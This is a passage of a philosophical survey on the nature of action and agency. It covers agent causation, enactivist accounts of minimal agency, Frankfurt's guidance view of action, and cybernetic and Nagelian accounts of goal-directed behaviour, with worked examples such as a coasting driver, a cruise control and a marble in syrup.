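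A radium atom decays spontaneously but does not choose to, so spontaneity in this sense cannot be enough for agency. Lowe answers that the will is also a rational power, which people exercise in the light of reasons. He denies that reasons are causes, so he thinks a person can respond to a reason without the reason causing her to will anything.

Other philosophers reserve the word "spontaneity" for responsiveness to reasons itself. Kant used it for the mind's own activity in thinking, rather than its passive reception of sensations. John McDowell, who took up the term in *Mind and World* (1994), connects this kind of freedom with responsiveness to reasons. Suppose a juror hears a conclusive alibi and decides that the defendant is innocent. The evidence leaves her no sensible alternative, but she has still made up her own mind, which she would not have done if somebody had hypnotised her into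 believing it. She would be no freer if she could have concluded from the same evidence that he was guilty.

In this sense, the sprinter starts spontaneously when the gun goes off. She goes because the gun is the signal, and she would stay in her blocks if she knew that the official was only testing it. The account does not fit spiders well, because it is doubtful that a spider responds to anything as a reason. For people, though, it seems to capture most of what Lowe wants. The sprinter differs from the radium atom because she responds to reasons, and it is not obvious what the absence of causes adds.

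### The objection from chance

An absence of causes may even make matters worse. Peter van Inwagen, himself an incompatibilist, imagines God repeatedly returning the universe to an earlier state and letting it run on. Suppose God does this a thousand times with the stalking cat, and she goes left round a bush 503 times and right 497 times. Everything about her was the same each time up to the moment she turned, including her hunger, eyesight and interest in the mouse, so nothing about her explains why she went left on one run and right on another. Her choice of direction looks like chance, and if it was chance, it is hard to see how she was the source of it.

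Clarke notes that, on Steward's own account of settling, an unstable atom's emission of a particle can also settle a matter when it occurs. So an agent must do more than settle matters.

One reply is that the important things need not be open. According to Clarke, Steward agrees with compatibilists that when we say someone could have decided otherwise, we often mean only that nobody forced her and that her ability to make decisions was working. So a kind woman need not have a one-in-a-thousand chance of pushing a child into the road. Only smaller things must be open, such as exactly how and when she moves. This makes the objection less alarming, but it also makes the openness seem less valuable. If the cat would have stalked the mouse anyway, it is not clear why slight randomness in where she puts her paws should make her the source of the stalking.

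A second reply is that an event can have a cause even if nothing made it inevitable, as Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1971. Whichever way the cat goes, she causes her body to go that way, so her turning is not just an accident that happens to her. This is true, but it leaves the difference between the two runs unexplained, and an agent-causal theorist probably has to accept that.

The most interesting reply draws on Steward's account of how animals cause things. She takes agent causation to be the influence of a whole animal on its own parts, not an influence from outside the physical world. A driver who presses the clutch pedal moves the clutch plates, even if she has never heard of them. Similarly, an animal that moves makes things happen among its neurons. When an animal dances, a vast number of neurons have to fire in the right order. Steward thinks this coordination looks like an enormous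 coincidence if we cite only the neurons' earlier states and the laws they obey, but not if we add that the animal was trying to dance. Coordinating its parts is part of what it is for the animal to try, so the trying does not come before the neural activity and set it off.

An atom does nothing like this when it decays, so the reply identifies a contribution that belongs to the animal. But the contribution would be just as real if each state of the animal determined the next. Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, argues that Steward needs a stronger case that agency and determinism are incompatible. As Steward summarises Beebee's central point, conditions that suffice by law for a movement need not include everything that causes it. If Beebee is right, a whole animal could be a cause even in a deterministic world. Steward disagrees, because she thinks that under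 determinism the animal's contribution would come from whatever earlier events made it inevitable. This is the most demanding form of the fourth reading of "internal", on which the agent is a source only if nothing earlier settles what the agent does.

### Agents as systems that maintain themselves

The second version of the view still treats the whole organism as the source of action but does not require an open future. It belongs to enactivism, an approach in cognitive science that explains minds through an organism's active interaction with its surroundings. Closely related organisational accounts in biology describe an organism as a network of processes that keep one another going. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) combines these ideas in a definition of minimal agency with three conditions.

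The first is individuality, which means that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings without relying on an observer. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell doesn't need one because it makes and repairs its own membrane.

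The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system must be an active source of its exchange with its surroundings. The third is normativity. The system must regulate the exchange by a standard of its own, at which it can fail. Planets cannot fail to obey the law of gravity, but a bacterium can fail to find food, and it suffers for it. Barandiaran and colleagues think that the conditions are individually necessary and jointly sufficient, and they illustrate them with these cases:

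| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

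The kitten needs to stay warm, so being warmed meets one of its own norms, but the mother does the warming. The patient's tremor comes from her own body but is not subject to any of her norms.

Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition describes how a system could be organised to satisfy the conditions. An agent is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network must also adjust its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help maintain it. The definition doesn't mention cells, and they allow that brain activity, habits or social practices could form such networks. They therefore don't consider life necessary for agency, though they count it as sufficient, at least where an organism has to regulate its exchanges.

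### Making the asymmetry precise

It is difficult to say what it means for an agent to be the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider whether the agent is whatever supplies the energy for its exchange with its environment. A gliding bird is a problem for this proposal. The wind supplies nearly all the force and the bird steers with small movements of its wings, yet gliding to a perch is surely something the bird does.

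They then consider whether the organism might be the source if changes in it reliably precede and predict changes in its surroundings. Statistical measures would probably miss the difference between a woman who dives off a cliff and one who falls off it, unless somebody could collect a great many nearly identical dives and falls. Gravity and the air dominate both descents for most of the way down, and the two differ physically only in a split second at the top.

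Their own proposal uses three equations. S is the state of the agent, and E is the state of its environment. Q stands for all the conditions that affect how the agent and environment influence each other, and p for some of them.

- dS/dt = F(S, E), under conditions Q
- dE/dt = G(S, E), under conditions Q
- Δp = H(S), over a limited stretch of time T

The first two equations are symmetrical. Each side changes in a way that depends on both, as happens with any two things that interact. The third is asymmetrical because the agent's state changes some of the conditions of the interaction itself. Barandiaran and colleagues call this modulation. At the top of the cliff, the diver is interacting with solid ground. She tenses her legs and jumps, and then she is in free fall. Gravity causes the fall, but by jumping she has changed how she and the world affect each other. The same jump in the middle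 of a field would have a very different effect, so what an agent can do by modulating depends on where it is.

On this account, the agent does not have to be free from stimuli. In the first equation, the environment acts on the agent all the time, and the third takes the agent's state as its input, whatever caused that state. So the shot can change the sprinter's state, and that change can then alter her relation to the blocks and the track. Barandiaran and colleagues quote an earlier description by Di Paolo of an action as a process whose first phase is sensing that things are getting worse, which means that an action of this kind typically begins with a response to something.

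They admit several difficulties. The modeler often decides whether a quantity counts as a condition of the interaction or as another variable in it. If so, the same system might be an agent in one model and not in another, which is awkward for a definition that was meant not to depend on an observer. They also say only that the environment "typically" does not modulate the exchange in the way an agent does. But a rising tide drastically changes the conditions in which a limpet lives twice a day. The definition needs its normativity requirement to exclude the tide, so asymmetry alone seems to rule out little.

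Reflexes are another open question. Barandiaran and colleagues want the agent to act as a whole, rather than be driven by a part that runs by itself. But a reflex can be useful to an organism while working more or less independently of the rest of it, and they are unsure what to say about such cases. The tremor case raises the same problem. They attribute asymmetry to the patient because her body is the "energetic and dynamic source" of the shaking. That comes close to the energy test they had rejected, and the whole patient hardly seems to drive a tremor.

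### A habit in a simulated robot

One test of the definition simulated a simple robot on a computer. A program linked the robot's sensors to its motors and recorded how the robot moved in each situation. When the robot came back to a similar situation, the program used this record to push it towards moving as it had before. Each repetition strengthened the record, and without repetition it faded. Under these rules the robot can develop something like a habit, a pattern of sensing and moving that persists because the robot keeps performing it.

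The robot's body does not meet the first condition, since it does nothing to produce or maintain itself, so the candidate for agency is the habit. The researcher who carried out the test argued that some habits count as autonomous individuals because they sustain themselves and would otherwise disappear. A habit also helps to drive the motors and so affects how the robot deals with its surroundings, which gives the habit some claim to asymmetry. When the surroundings changed, the habits could adapt in ways that helped them survive.

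Normativity is the hardest condition to assess. The researcher compared the habits with two kinds of bacterial movement, only one of which depends on the state of the cell's metabolism. An organism whose response depends on its own condition is more plausibly regulating itself by its own norm. In the simulation, the rules that strengthen and weaken the record are the same whether a habit is thriving or dying out, so it is doubtful that the habit is responding to its own needs, even when the outcome suits them. A self-sustaining pattern can probably meet the first condition without metabolism, but the model gives weaker evidence that it can meet all three.

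### Self-propelled particles and a thinner notion of source

*Interactive agential dynamics* (Brancazio, 2023) argues that we often need much less. The argument starts from active matter, which physicists define as large collections of things that propel themselves. These things include starlings and fish, but also some oil droplets and Janus particles, which are tiny particles with two different surfaces that can support different chemical reactions.

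In the Vicsek model, a standard model of active matter, each particle repeatedly adjusts its direction to match the average of its neighbours. This rule is enough to produce flocking. When researchers add noise to represent conditions such as fog or murky water, the flock breaks up into random movement once the noise reaches a certain level. Brancazio describes an experiment in which oil droplets in a narrow space formed unstable bands and then scattered. When the walls were farther apart, the bands became stable and could pass through oncoming bands and re-form. Other non-living groups can follow heat gradients and get round obstacles.

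Scientists often explain similar behaviour in animals by memory, anticipation or following a leader. Brancazio argues that they may be overestimating how much cognition the behaviour requires. Brancazio proposes starting with a thin notion of an agent, as an individual that is the causal source of an asymmetry in that it sets itself apart from its environment and acts towards it. We can add cognition when this notion fails to explain what we see.

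This is good advice about explanation, but it does not show that a droplet and a starling are sources of movement in the same sense. We cannot use a model that ignores the differences between birds and particles to find out whether those differences matter. Such a model does show that a group's movement can look purposeful when no member has a purpose, which is a reason to be cautious about judging agency from behaviour.

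Brancazio also argues that interactions between individuals guide and constrain them, and cannot be reduced to what each individual contributes. This conclusion fits less well with the idea of a source. In a flock, each starling's movements depend on those of its neighbours. When the flock swerves, each bird propels itself, but it may be a mistake to look for one bird in which the swerve began.

### Organisation and emergence

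Barandiaran has since developed the case for a thicker notion of agency in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), which begins by comparing energies. A whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule, yet it can set millions of people travelling to another country. Pushing them there would take between a billion and a million billion joules. A slight lengthening of the day can similarly set birds migrating. In both cases the trigger is external, but the motive force comes from within the travellers, and Barandiaran thinks we cannot explain the journey without mentioning how they are organised.

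He distinguishes two ways a whole can have properties its parts lack. When a liquid crystallises, its molecules settle into a regular pattern. He calls this structural emergence, and physicists can describe it with general laws. Organisational emergence occurs when different parts do different jobs that together keep the whole in existence. His example is a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell. One chemical turns into a second, the second turns into a third and also yields material for a membrane, and the third combines with food to make the first again. If the second chemical produces membrane too slowly, the protocell bursts or falls apart. So the second chemical ought to produce membrane at a certain rate, and nobody outside the protocell had to set that rate.

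On this account, a tornado is not yet an agent. It holds together for a while and affects its surroundings, but it can do nothing to survive when the weather changes. The same seems to apply to a Janus particle that runs out of fuel. Barandiaran would therefore require more than Brancazio's thin notion before calling something an agent in the full sense.

Barandiaran's view of causation resembles Steward's. The size of a sieve's holes explains why fine flour falls through and lumps stay on top, and tracking each grain would add little. Similarly, he argues, an organism selects among the small fluctuations in its parts and channels some of them into action. On his view, the organism's self-determination matters, not an earlier event. A sceptic will say that this shows only which explanations are useful. Barandiaran grants that the organisation is nothing over and above all the parts and their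 relations, so it is not clear that it adds a cause. But a compatibilist about agency does not need an additional cause, only a real difference between systems that work like this and systems that do not.

He also insists that an agent's organisation leaves it open to its environment, which can affect what it responds to and what it tries to achieve. This is a theme of *Outonomy* (2026), a collection on autonomy beyond the individual that he edited with Arantza Etxeberria. Such openness makes self-determination a matter of degree and moves this version of the view even further from the idea that an action must not depend on anything outside the agent.

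### A cat in a deterministic world

Steward and the enactivists would agree on a good deal about the cat stalking the mouse. Both would say that the cat herself does the stalking, rather than a belief or desire inside her, and that this is true even though the mouse set her off. Both would also say that we can't understand what her neurons and muscles are doing without mentioning the whole animal.

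If determinism is true, Steward must either give up her view or say that the cat is not stalking anything, because the past settled each of the cat's steps before she took it. Barandiaran's account of the cat stays the same, because he says that the fluctuations an organism selects from may be deterministic or random, and the cat still regulates her interactions with the world in ways that keep her alive.

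Steward and the enactivists also draw the boundary of agency in different places. Steward applies her argument to animals above a certain level of complexity, which she thinks have at least a rudimentary point of view. The enactivists include bacteria and protocells, which Barandiaran says are a long way from having intentions. Steward, however, counts aimless pacing and fiddling as actions because the agent settles how her body moves. To count pacing as an action, the enactivists have to find a norm that it serves. They could say that it relieves some tension or maintains a habit, but without such a norm they would have to class it with the tremor.

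## The view that guidance matters and initiation does not

Causal theorists and agent-causal theorists disagree about what causes an action, but they agree that whether a movement is an action depends on what caused it. In *The problem of action* (1988, first published in 1978), Harry Frankfurt argues instead that a movement is an action if the agent guides it while it is happening, whatever caused it.

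### Frankfurt's case against antecedents

Frankfurt supposes that actions are as likely to have causes as other events are, but he denies that an event must have any particular kind of causal history to be an action.

One of Frankfurt's reasons is the deviant causal chain, as in the case of the nervous climber. He thinks causal theories will always face such cases, because whatever prior causes a theorist picks may be over by the time the movement occurs. The agent could then lose all connection with her body just when she is supposed to start acting.

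Frankfurt also argues from self-knowledge. Someone stirring soup usually knows that she is stirring it. If actions differed from mere movements only in what caused them, he says, she could not know this from her awareness of what is happening now. She would have to work it out from her understanding of what caused her hand to move, and nobody stirring soup seems to do that.

Both arguments work best against a theory on which the mental cause operates only before the movement begins. Causalists who say that the intention also sustains the movement can answer both. The lecture notes *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action* give the example of someone swimming the Channel, whose intention keeps her going until she abandons it and climbs into the boat. Her intention connects her with her movements throughout the swim, and she may know what she is doing partly because she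 is aware of that intention.

### Pupils and spiders

Frankfurt bases his own account on purposive movement. He says a movement is purposive when its course is subject to adjustments that compensate for interference, provided that whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. Suppose a lorry skids into a car and knocks it out of its lane, then bounces off a crash barrier and knocks it back in. The car has returned to its course, but the skid explains both knocks, so the return was not purposive. If the driver had steered the car back, the skid would explain only why it left the lane.

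Not every purposive movement is an action. As the light changes, a mechanism in a person's body adjusts her pupils, but she is not adjusting them herself. For Frankfurt, an action is a purposive movement that the agent guides. Aguilar (2020) points out in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance* that Frankfurt must then explain what guidance is and when it belongs to the agent rather than to some local process in her body.

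If guiding a movement were a further action, the agent would have to guide that too, and so on without end. Frankfurt avoids this regress by saying that we do not normally guide the mechanism that adjusts the movement. When we act, that mechanism's activity is our guidance of the movement.

He wants the account to cover other animals as well. A spider walking along moves its own legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, they move in much the same way, but the spider is not walking. Frankfurt thinks this is the same contrast that we find between a person who raises her arm and a person whose arm somebody else lifts. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

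1. There is a contrast between acting and being moved in the lives of spiders.
2. The contrast in human lives is the same one.
3. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate.
4. So intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders.
5. So intention cannot explain the contrast in humans.

The lecture suggests attacking the second premise. The strings seem to matter for the same reason whether they are tied to a spider or a person. This is a reason to doubt the consistent view, open to a causalist, that a person acts when her intention causes her movement but a spider's acting consists in something simpler. Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, also wants one account for all agents. Lionesses stalk, sharks mate and ants walk home, and people tie their shoelaces without obviously forming an intention to do so.

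A causalist might do better to require something simpler than an intention. Alfred Mele allows that low-level representations of a movement's path can partly account for an action, and a spider might have them. If so, Frankfurt's argument counts only against requiring an intention, and action may still need a simpler inner cause.

### The driver who does nothing

Frankfurt's best-known example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and may never intervene. Frankfurt says the car is still moving under his guidance, because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so more or less effectively. Similarly, an arm movement can be purposive even if the mechanisms that would correct its path never have to act, because they would have acted if something had interfered with the movement.

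Di Nucci calls this a passive form of control, also known as standby control. The force that moves the car comes from outside the driver, and the trigger might too, if a passenger released the handbrake.

One might object that the driver is only letting something happen, because someone can be ready to step in without being the one who acts. For example, a driving instructor with a second brake pedal is ready to brake throughout the lesson, but the learner is the one driving the car.

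Frankfurt himself imagined a more extreme case in 1969, in which a man called Black wants Jones to do something, such as kill Smith. Black will manipulate Jones's brain if Jones seems about to decide against it, but Jones kills Smith for his own reasons and Black never has to intervene. Di Nucci remarks in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* that, on the guidance view, Black still seems to take part in the killing because he could have corrected or stopped it, which is a strange result.

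Frankfurt's definition suggests the start of a reply. He says that the readiness to make adjustments tends to ensure that the behaviour is accomplished, which a readiness only to stop it would not do. Suppose a physiotherapist lifts a patient's arm, and the patient would pull away if it hurt. The patient is letting her arm go up. If she would also take over the lifting if the physiotherapist's grip slackened, she comes closer to raising it herself. In the same way, a driver who would only brake for a child in the road is letting his car roll. If he would also steer round potholes and start the engine if the car slowed down, he is taking it to the bottom of the hill.

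This rules out an instructor who would only brake, but not Black, who is ready to make sure the killing is carried out. Frankfurt could exclude Black by limiting guidance to movements of the agent's own body. But the car is not part of the driver's body either, so the coasting case would then be only an analogy.

Mele objects that people can act without being ready to intervene. Carter's student essay *The Coast is Not Clear* (2023) describes two of his cases. In one, a driver is happy to coast and would try to intervene if he had to, but a mind-reading demon would then paralyse him. The demon never does anything, and the driver seems to be coasting on purpose even though he could not have intervened. In the other, a reckless driver has decided to keep coasting no matter what. He too seems to be coasting on purpose, though he is not prepared to intervene. Mele thinks it makes sense to say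 that the coasting driver intends to coast.

Carter replies that the reckless driver is prepared to intervene in the sense that he can. If he saw his family standing in the road, he would brake despite his resolution. It is plausible that most reckless drivers would, but this reply treats being prepared as the same thing as being in a position to act, which Frankfurt listed separately.

Carter answers the demon case by rejecting all examples of its kind, and acknowledges that Frankfurt could not do the same, since the demon is so much like Black. A better answer draws on Di Nucci's suggestion that guidance might consist in having certain dispositions. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though the foam would stop it breaking. Similarly, the driver may still have the ability to steer, even though the demon would stop him using it. Frankfurt would have to change his wording, since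 this driver is not in a position to intervene effectively, but he could keep the idea behind it.

### Control as success across circumstances

What the driver would do if something went wrong seems to matter more than what he actually does. Joshua Shepherd, in *The Shape of Agency* (2021), develops this thought into an account of control. Roughly, an agent has control to the extent that she can repeatedly make her behaviour match her intention across a large and well-chosen range of circumstances. A simple way to put a number on this is:

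control = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + ... + wₙsₙ

Here each s is 1 if the agent would succeed in a given circumstance and 0 if she would not. Each w is the weight we give to that circumstance, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose two cars coast down the same empty road on a still day, and both reach the bottom safely. One driver is awake and the other has fallen asleep. This is how they would have done in five circumstances:

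| Circumstance | Driver awake | Driver asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 1 | 1 |
| Strong side wind | 1 | 0 |
| Pothole | 1 | 0 |
| Deer in the road | 1 | 0 |
| Black ice | 0 | 0 |

If all five circumstances have equal weight, the driver who is awake scores 0.8 and the sleeping driver 0.2, although the two cars did the same thing on the day. If we instead weight the circumstances by how often they occur, with a clear road 80% of the time and each of the others 5%, the scores are 0.95 and 0.8. A sleeping driver has no control, so 0.8 is absurd, and even 0.2 is too high. The range of circumstances has to include enough interference to distinguish control from good luck, and we have to compare the agent's success with what would have happened without her.

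Even then, we cannot tell from success across circumstances whether the agent is responsible for it. With high enough barriers along both sides of the road, the sleeping driver's car might get down safely in almost any weather.

In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley agrees that control makes a movement an action, but denies that control has to be guidance. On her theory, control involves an aim condition, a modal condition and an explanatory condition. A leopard may guide its kill from start to finish, but a frog that catches a fly with its tongue is more like someone who points a gun and shoots. If the frog cannot correct its tongue's path on the way to the fly, the strike is not purposive by Frankfurt's definition. Yet the frog may still succeed across many circumstances, because it would have aimed elsewhere if the fly had been elsewhere.

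Aguilar calls such movements ballistic actions and treats them as exceptions to Frankfurt's claim that agents stay in touch with what they are doing. They are the hardest cases for anyone who thinks initiation does not matter, since the frog can control its strike only before or as the strike begins. A defender could say that the frog guides a longer action, in which it tracks the fly, turns towards it and finally strikes. This may be true of the frog, but it is less convincing for a person who swats at a mosquito the moment she sees it. Guidance is probably not necessary for every action, although it may still be sufficient.

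### Guiding a movement that something else started

Kieran Setiya claims that guidance without initiation can be sufficient for intentional agency. Suppose a man listening to a band finds that his foot is tapping. He did not decide to tap it, but he enjoys it and keeps it going, speeding up when he falls behind the drummer. He is now tapping his foot intentionally, although no intention started the movement.

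An opponent could say that he began a new action when he noticed his foot and took over the tapping, and that his intention initiated this new action. But the tapping had already begun, and only his guidance of it started at that moment. The opponent is now claiming that an intention must start the guidance, rather than the movement, and Setiya need not deny this.

Di Nucci considers a version of the Black story in which the outside influence comes earlier. Black interferes with Jones's brain just before Jones makes up his mind, so that he decides to kill Smith, and then leaves him to carry out the killing. Di Nucci compares Black to someone who grabs a steering wheel just long enough to send the car towards the right exit, and then lets the driver continue. If the killing takes some skill, Jones will have to do a lot to guide it.

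On Frankfurt's account, the killing that follows is Jones's action because he guides it. That seems right, even if we would blame Black for making him decide to kill. But this case supports Frankfurt's account less than the foot-tapping case does. Jones's intention still causes his movements, so a causalist can also say that he acts. The story suggests only that the intention can originate outside him.

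### Whether guidance is an inner cause after all

A causalist may suspect that Frankfurt has only moved the inner cause from initiation to guidance, because a readiness to correct a movement is a state of the agent and Frankfurt himself speaks of causal mechanisms. Di Nucci, who defends the guidance view, accepts that causal mechanisms may constitute guidance. He objects only to identifying the causes of action with mental states that have particular contents.

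Still, being ready to affect something is different from affecting it. A smoke alarm that stays silent all year may be working perfectly, but it has not caused anything in the house. Likewise, if the car rolls down the hill without trouble, the driver's readiness contributes nothing to its motion. When someone walks down a rocky path, she constantly corrects her balance, and the mechanism that makes these corrections helps cause her movement. So the guidance view always requires something inside the agent, but requires it to cause the movement only when there is something to correct.

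Causalists can go further and argue that an intention does the guiding. Frankfurt had objected that nothing can guide an event from "a temporal distance". Aguilar considers Bishop's account of how an intention could sustain a movement. On this account, when a person forms an intention to move, her motor system sets up a temporary control mechanism, which uses feedback to produce and maintain the movement. The intention sustains the movement by playing the right role in this mechanism. If Bishop is right, Frankfurt correctly saw that guidance is important to action, but a causal theory can explain it.

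Aguilar doubts that the explanation is complete, because something has to receive the feedback, process it and send back corrections, and it is hard to see how a single intention could do this. If some part of the control mechanism does it, we can ask how that part does it, which threatens a regress. Bishop sometimes says that the feedback goes to the agent's "central mental processes", but he says little about what these are. Aguilar thinks they come close to the unexplained agent-cause that Bishop wanted to avoid.

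The regress seems the smaller problem. A thermostat compares the temperature with its setting without any part of it understanding either, so whatever receives the feedback need not be a little agent. The vagueness about central processes is more serious. Frankfurt is no clearer, since, as Aguilar notes, he says very little about how guidance works in nature. Aguilar remains optimistic that a causal account can succeed.

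### When guidance belongs to the agent

Frankfurt defines action as movement guided by the agent, which may assume what he set out to explain. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* points out that many things guide movements. A web guides a spider's steps, and an exercise bike whose wheels turn by themselves would guide the legs of anyone strapped to it. Frankfurt must mean guidance that we can attribute to the agent. But to explain when guidance is attributable to the agent, we may have to explain what it is for an agent to do something.

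Buehler looks to psychology for an answer. His example is a macaque searching bushes for raspberries. The monkey guides its attention from one spot to the next until a bright object appears at the edge of its view and captures its attention. Buehler proposes that a primate guides its attention when its central executive system controls the shift. This system coordinates information from the senses and other mental capacities, switches between tasks, keeps relevant memories active and suppresses distractions.

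Part of Buehler's evidence comes from experiments by Olivers and Eimer, in which people memorised a colour, searched a display for something else and took a memory test. The memorised colour affected where they looked during the search, and the effect doubled when they could not predict whether the search or the memory test would come first. Buehler takes this to mean that the executive system was then giving resources to both tasks, so the colour had more influence. Lavie and colleagues found that people attended to distractors more often while they were also generating random numbers or doing calculations. This suggests that ignoring distractors uses the same limited resources as those tasks.

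The experiments connect executive control with how well people search. Buehler connects it with guidance by relying on our intuitions about which shifts of attention a person or monkey guides. These intuitions seem sound in clear cases, such as the macaque's. If pupils normally respond to light without executive control, the proposal would also explain why a person does not guide them.

A critic could reply that the executive system is just another part of the animal. Buehler answers that this system brings the animal's capacities together in the service of the animal's goals, so we can credit its work to the whole animal. McAdam made a similar point about the players in a football team. Buehler's answer gives Frankfurt's phrase some content, although it relies on our knowing which goals are the animal's own.

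Buehler's proposal is also narrower than Frankfurt's. He defends it only for primates' visual attention, and says that extending it to all their actions would take more work. For other animals, he conjectures that some central structure, which need not be psychological, plays a similar role. Until someone identifies such a structure in spiders, the account does not show that the same thing makes the difference in them and in us.

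Buehler's account also makes initiation part of an agent's control, because the executive system switches tasks by dropping one and initiating another. But something can prompt the agent to start, so the macaque could begin its search because it smelled fruit.

### What the view keeps and what it drops

The guidance view still requires something inside the agent to connect her with her movement. This must be a mechanism that is ready to correct the movement while it is under way, and the mechanism's activity must count as hers. But the connection need not be an intention, no inner state has to start the movement, and the force that drives the movement can come from outside her body.

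On this view, the spontaneity requirement is therefore unnecessary. The starting gun sets the sprinter off, but she acts because she keeps her balance and stays in her lane. The man blown through a doorway by the wind does not act while he is helpless. He starts to act if he regains his footing and steers away from the door frame, even though the wind is still pushing him.

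## The view that goal-directedness is correction towards an end

Frankfurt started from purposive movement, which compensates for interference, and then asked when such a movement belongs to an agent. Other writers asked only what it is for anything, including a missile or an embryo, to have a goal. They thought the answer lay in how the thing corrects its course towards some end. On most of their accounts, what set the thing going makes no difference to whether it has a goal.

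### The torpedo and the glass of water

The best-known early account grew out of wartime engineering. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. They then wrote a short essay about purpose with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed classifying behaviour only by what goes into an object and what comes out, ignoring how the object works inside.

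Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. A clock does not behave purposefully, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its hands are not moving towards any final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target does behave purposefully. It uses negative feedback, which means that it receives signals from the target that show how far off it is, and steers to reduce that error. Because the torpedo responds to its present error, we can explain its movement by its goal without making a later event the cause of an earlier one. Scientists had grown suspicious of goals because such explanations seemed to require this backwards causation.

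Rosenblueth and his co-authors thought people work in a similar way. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, may seem normal at rest. But if a doctor asks him to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects swings in the same way, so they suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

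Their account does include one inner condition: behaviour is purposeful only if it is active, meaning that the object supplies the energy for it. This is the first of the five readings of "internal", and the sprinter meets it. But they class a soaring bird as passive, since the wind supplies the energy, and they would presumably say the same of Frankfurt's coasting driver. Barandiaran and colleagues rejected an energy test because of cases like the bird. Error correction doesn't depend on what supplies the energy, so the account would lose little by dropping this condition.

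The frog's strike at a fly is a harder case for them, because it is probably too fast for the frog to correct. They call the strike purposeful behaviour without feedback, yet they also say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. They seem to mean that the goal must send a signal at some time, and the frog does see the fly before it strikes.

### Persistence, plasticity and a gust of wind

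Philosophers later looked for a definition that did not mention any particular mechanism. In 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff emphasised that a goal-directed system's responses match changes in its surroundings, so that the end still comes about. In 1953, R. B. Braithwaite emphasised the range of circumstances in which the system would reach the same end. Ernest Nagel drew on this work and made two properties central. A system is persistent if, within limits, it adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from its goal. It is plastic if it can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points.

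Nagel's example is the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. If someone drinks a lot of water or sweats heavily, her kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and her muscles change how fast they release water into it.

A car's cruise control is simpler to put into an equation. Suppose the driver has set a speed g and the car is travelling at speed x. The error is e = g − x. In an idealised design, the speed changes at a rate proportional to the error:

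dx/dt = ke

If g stays the same, then de/dt = −ke. Starting from an error of e₀, the error after t seconds is:

e = e₀ exp(−kt)

Say the driver has set 100 km/h, and k is 0.5 per second. A gust slows the car to 90 km/h and then dies away.

| Seconds after the gust | Error (km/h) | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 96.3 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 98.6 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 99.5 |

The car's recovery shows persistence. If the car had come off a hill at 110 km/h instead, the same equation would have brought it down to 100, which shows plasticity. The equation represents neither the cause of the error nor whatever switched the cruise control on. The car would correct its speed in the same way whether the driver or a timer had switched it on.

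Correction of this kind has limits. If readings of the speed arrived more than about 3.1 seconds late (π/2 divided by k), the car would swing further and further above and below 100, much as the patient's hand does with the glass. The car also lags behind a moving target. If the driver raises the set speed by 1 km/h every second, the car ends up 2 km/h behind it, because only an error of that size makes the car speed up as fast as the target does. A cat avoids this sort of lag by running to where the mouse is going to be. Rosenblueth and colleagues call this predictive behaviour, and contrast it with that of an amoeba, which merely follows whatever attracts it.

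### A marble that obeys the same equation

Now put a marble in a bowl of thick syrup and nudge it a little way up the side. Near the bottom of the bowl, the force pulling the marble back is roughly proportional to its distance x from the lowest point, so we can write it as sx. The syrup resists with a force proportional to the marble's speed, with a constant c. If the syrup is thick enough for momentum not to matter, the two forces balance, which gives:

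dx/dt = (s/c)(0 − x)

This is the cruise control's equation, with a goal of 0 and k equal to s/c. If s/c is 0.5 per second, a marble that starts 10 mm from the lowest point will be 3.7 mm away after two seconds. The marble recovers from nudges and returns from any side of the bowl, so it is both persistent and plastic, but hardly anyone thinks it has a goal.

The problem is widespread, because anything that settles into an equilibrium behaves like this to some extent. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* compares the search for stability results in mechanics with arguments about persistence in biology. Nagel accepted that if such systems counted as goal-directed, nearly every process would, and the term would be useless.

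Rosenblueth and colleagues could perhaps exclude the marble as passive, since the finger that nudged it supplied the energy for its return. But if we used a steel marble and put a battery-powered electromagnet under the bowl, the system would supply some of the energy itself without being any more goal-directed.

### Nagel's reply

Nagel replied that the variables that control a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The marble seems to fail this condition because its distance from the bottom determines the force that pulls it back.

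It is not obvious which variables have to be independent. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tries out several possibilities and finds a counterexample to each:

- Perhaps at least two independent variables must affect the system. But if a pendulum hangs from a rubber band, the local temperature changes its length, and nobody can work out the temperature from the force of gravity. This pendulum meets the condition and still has no goal.
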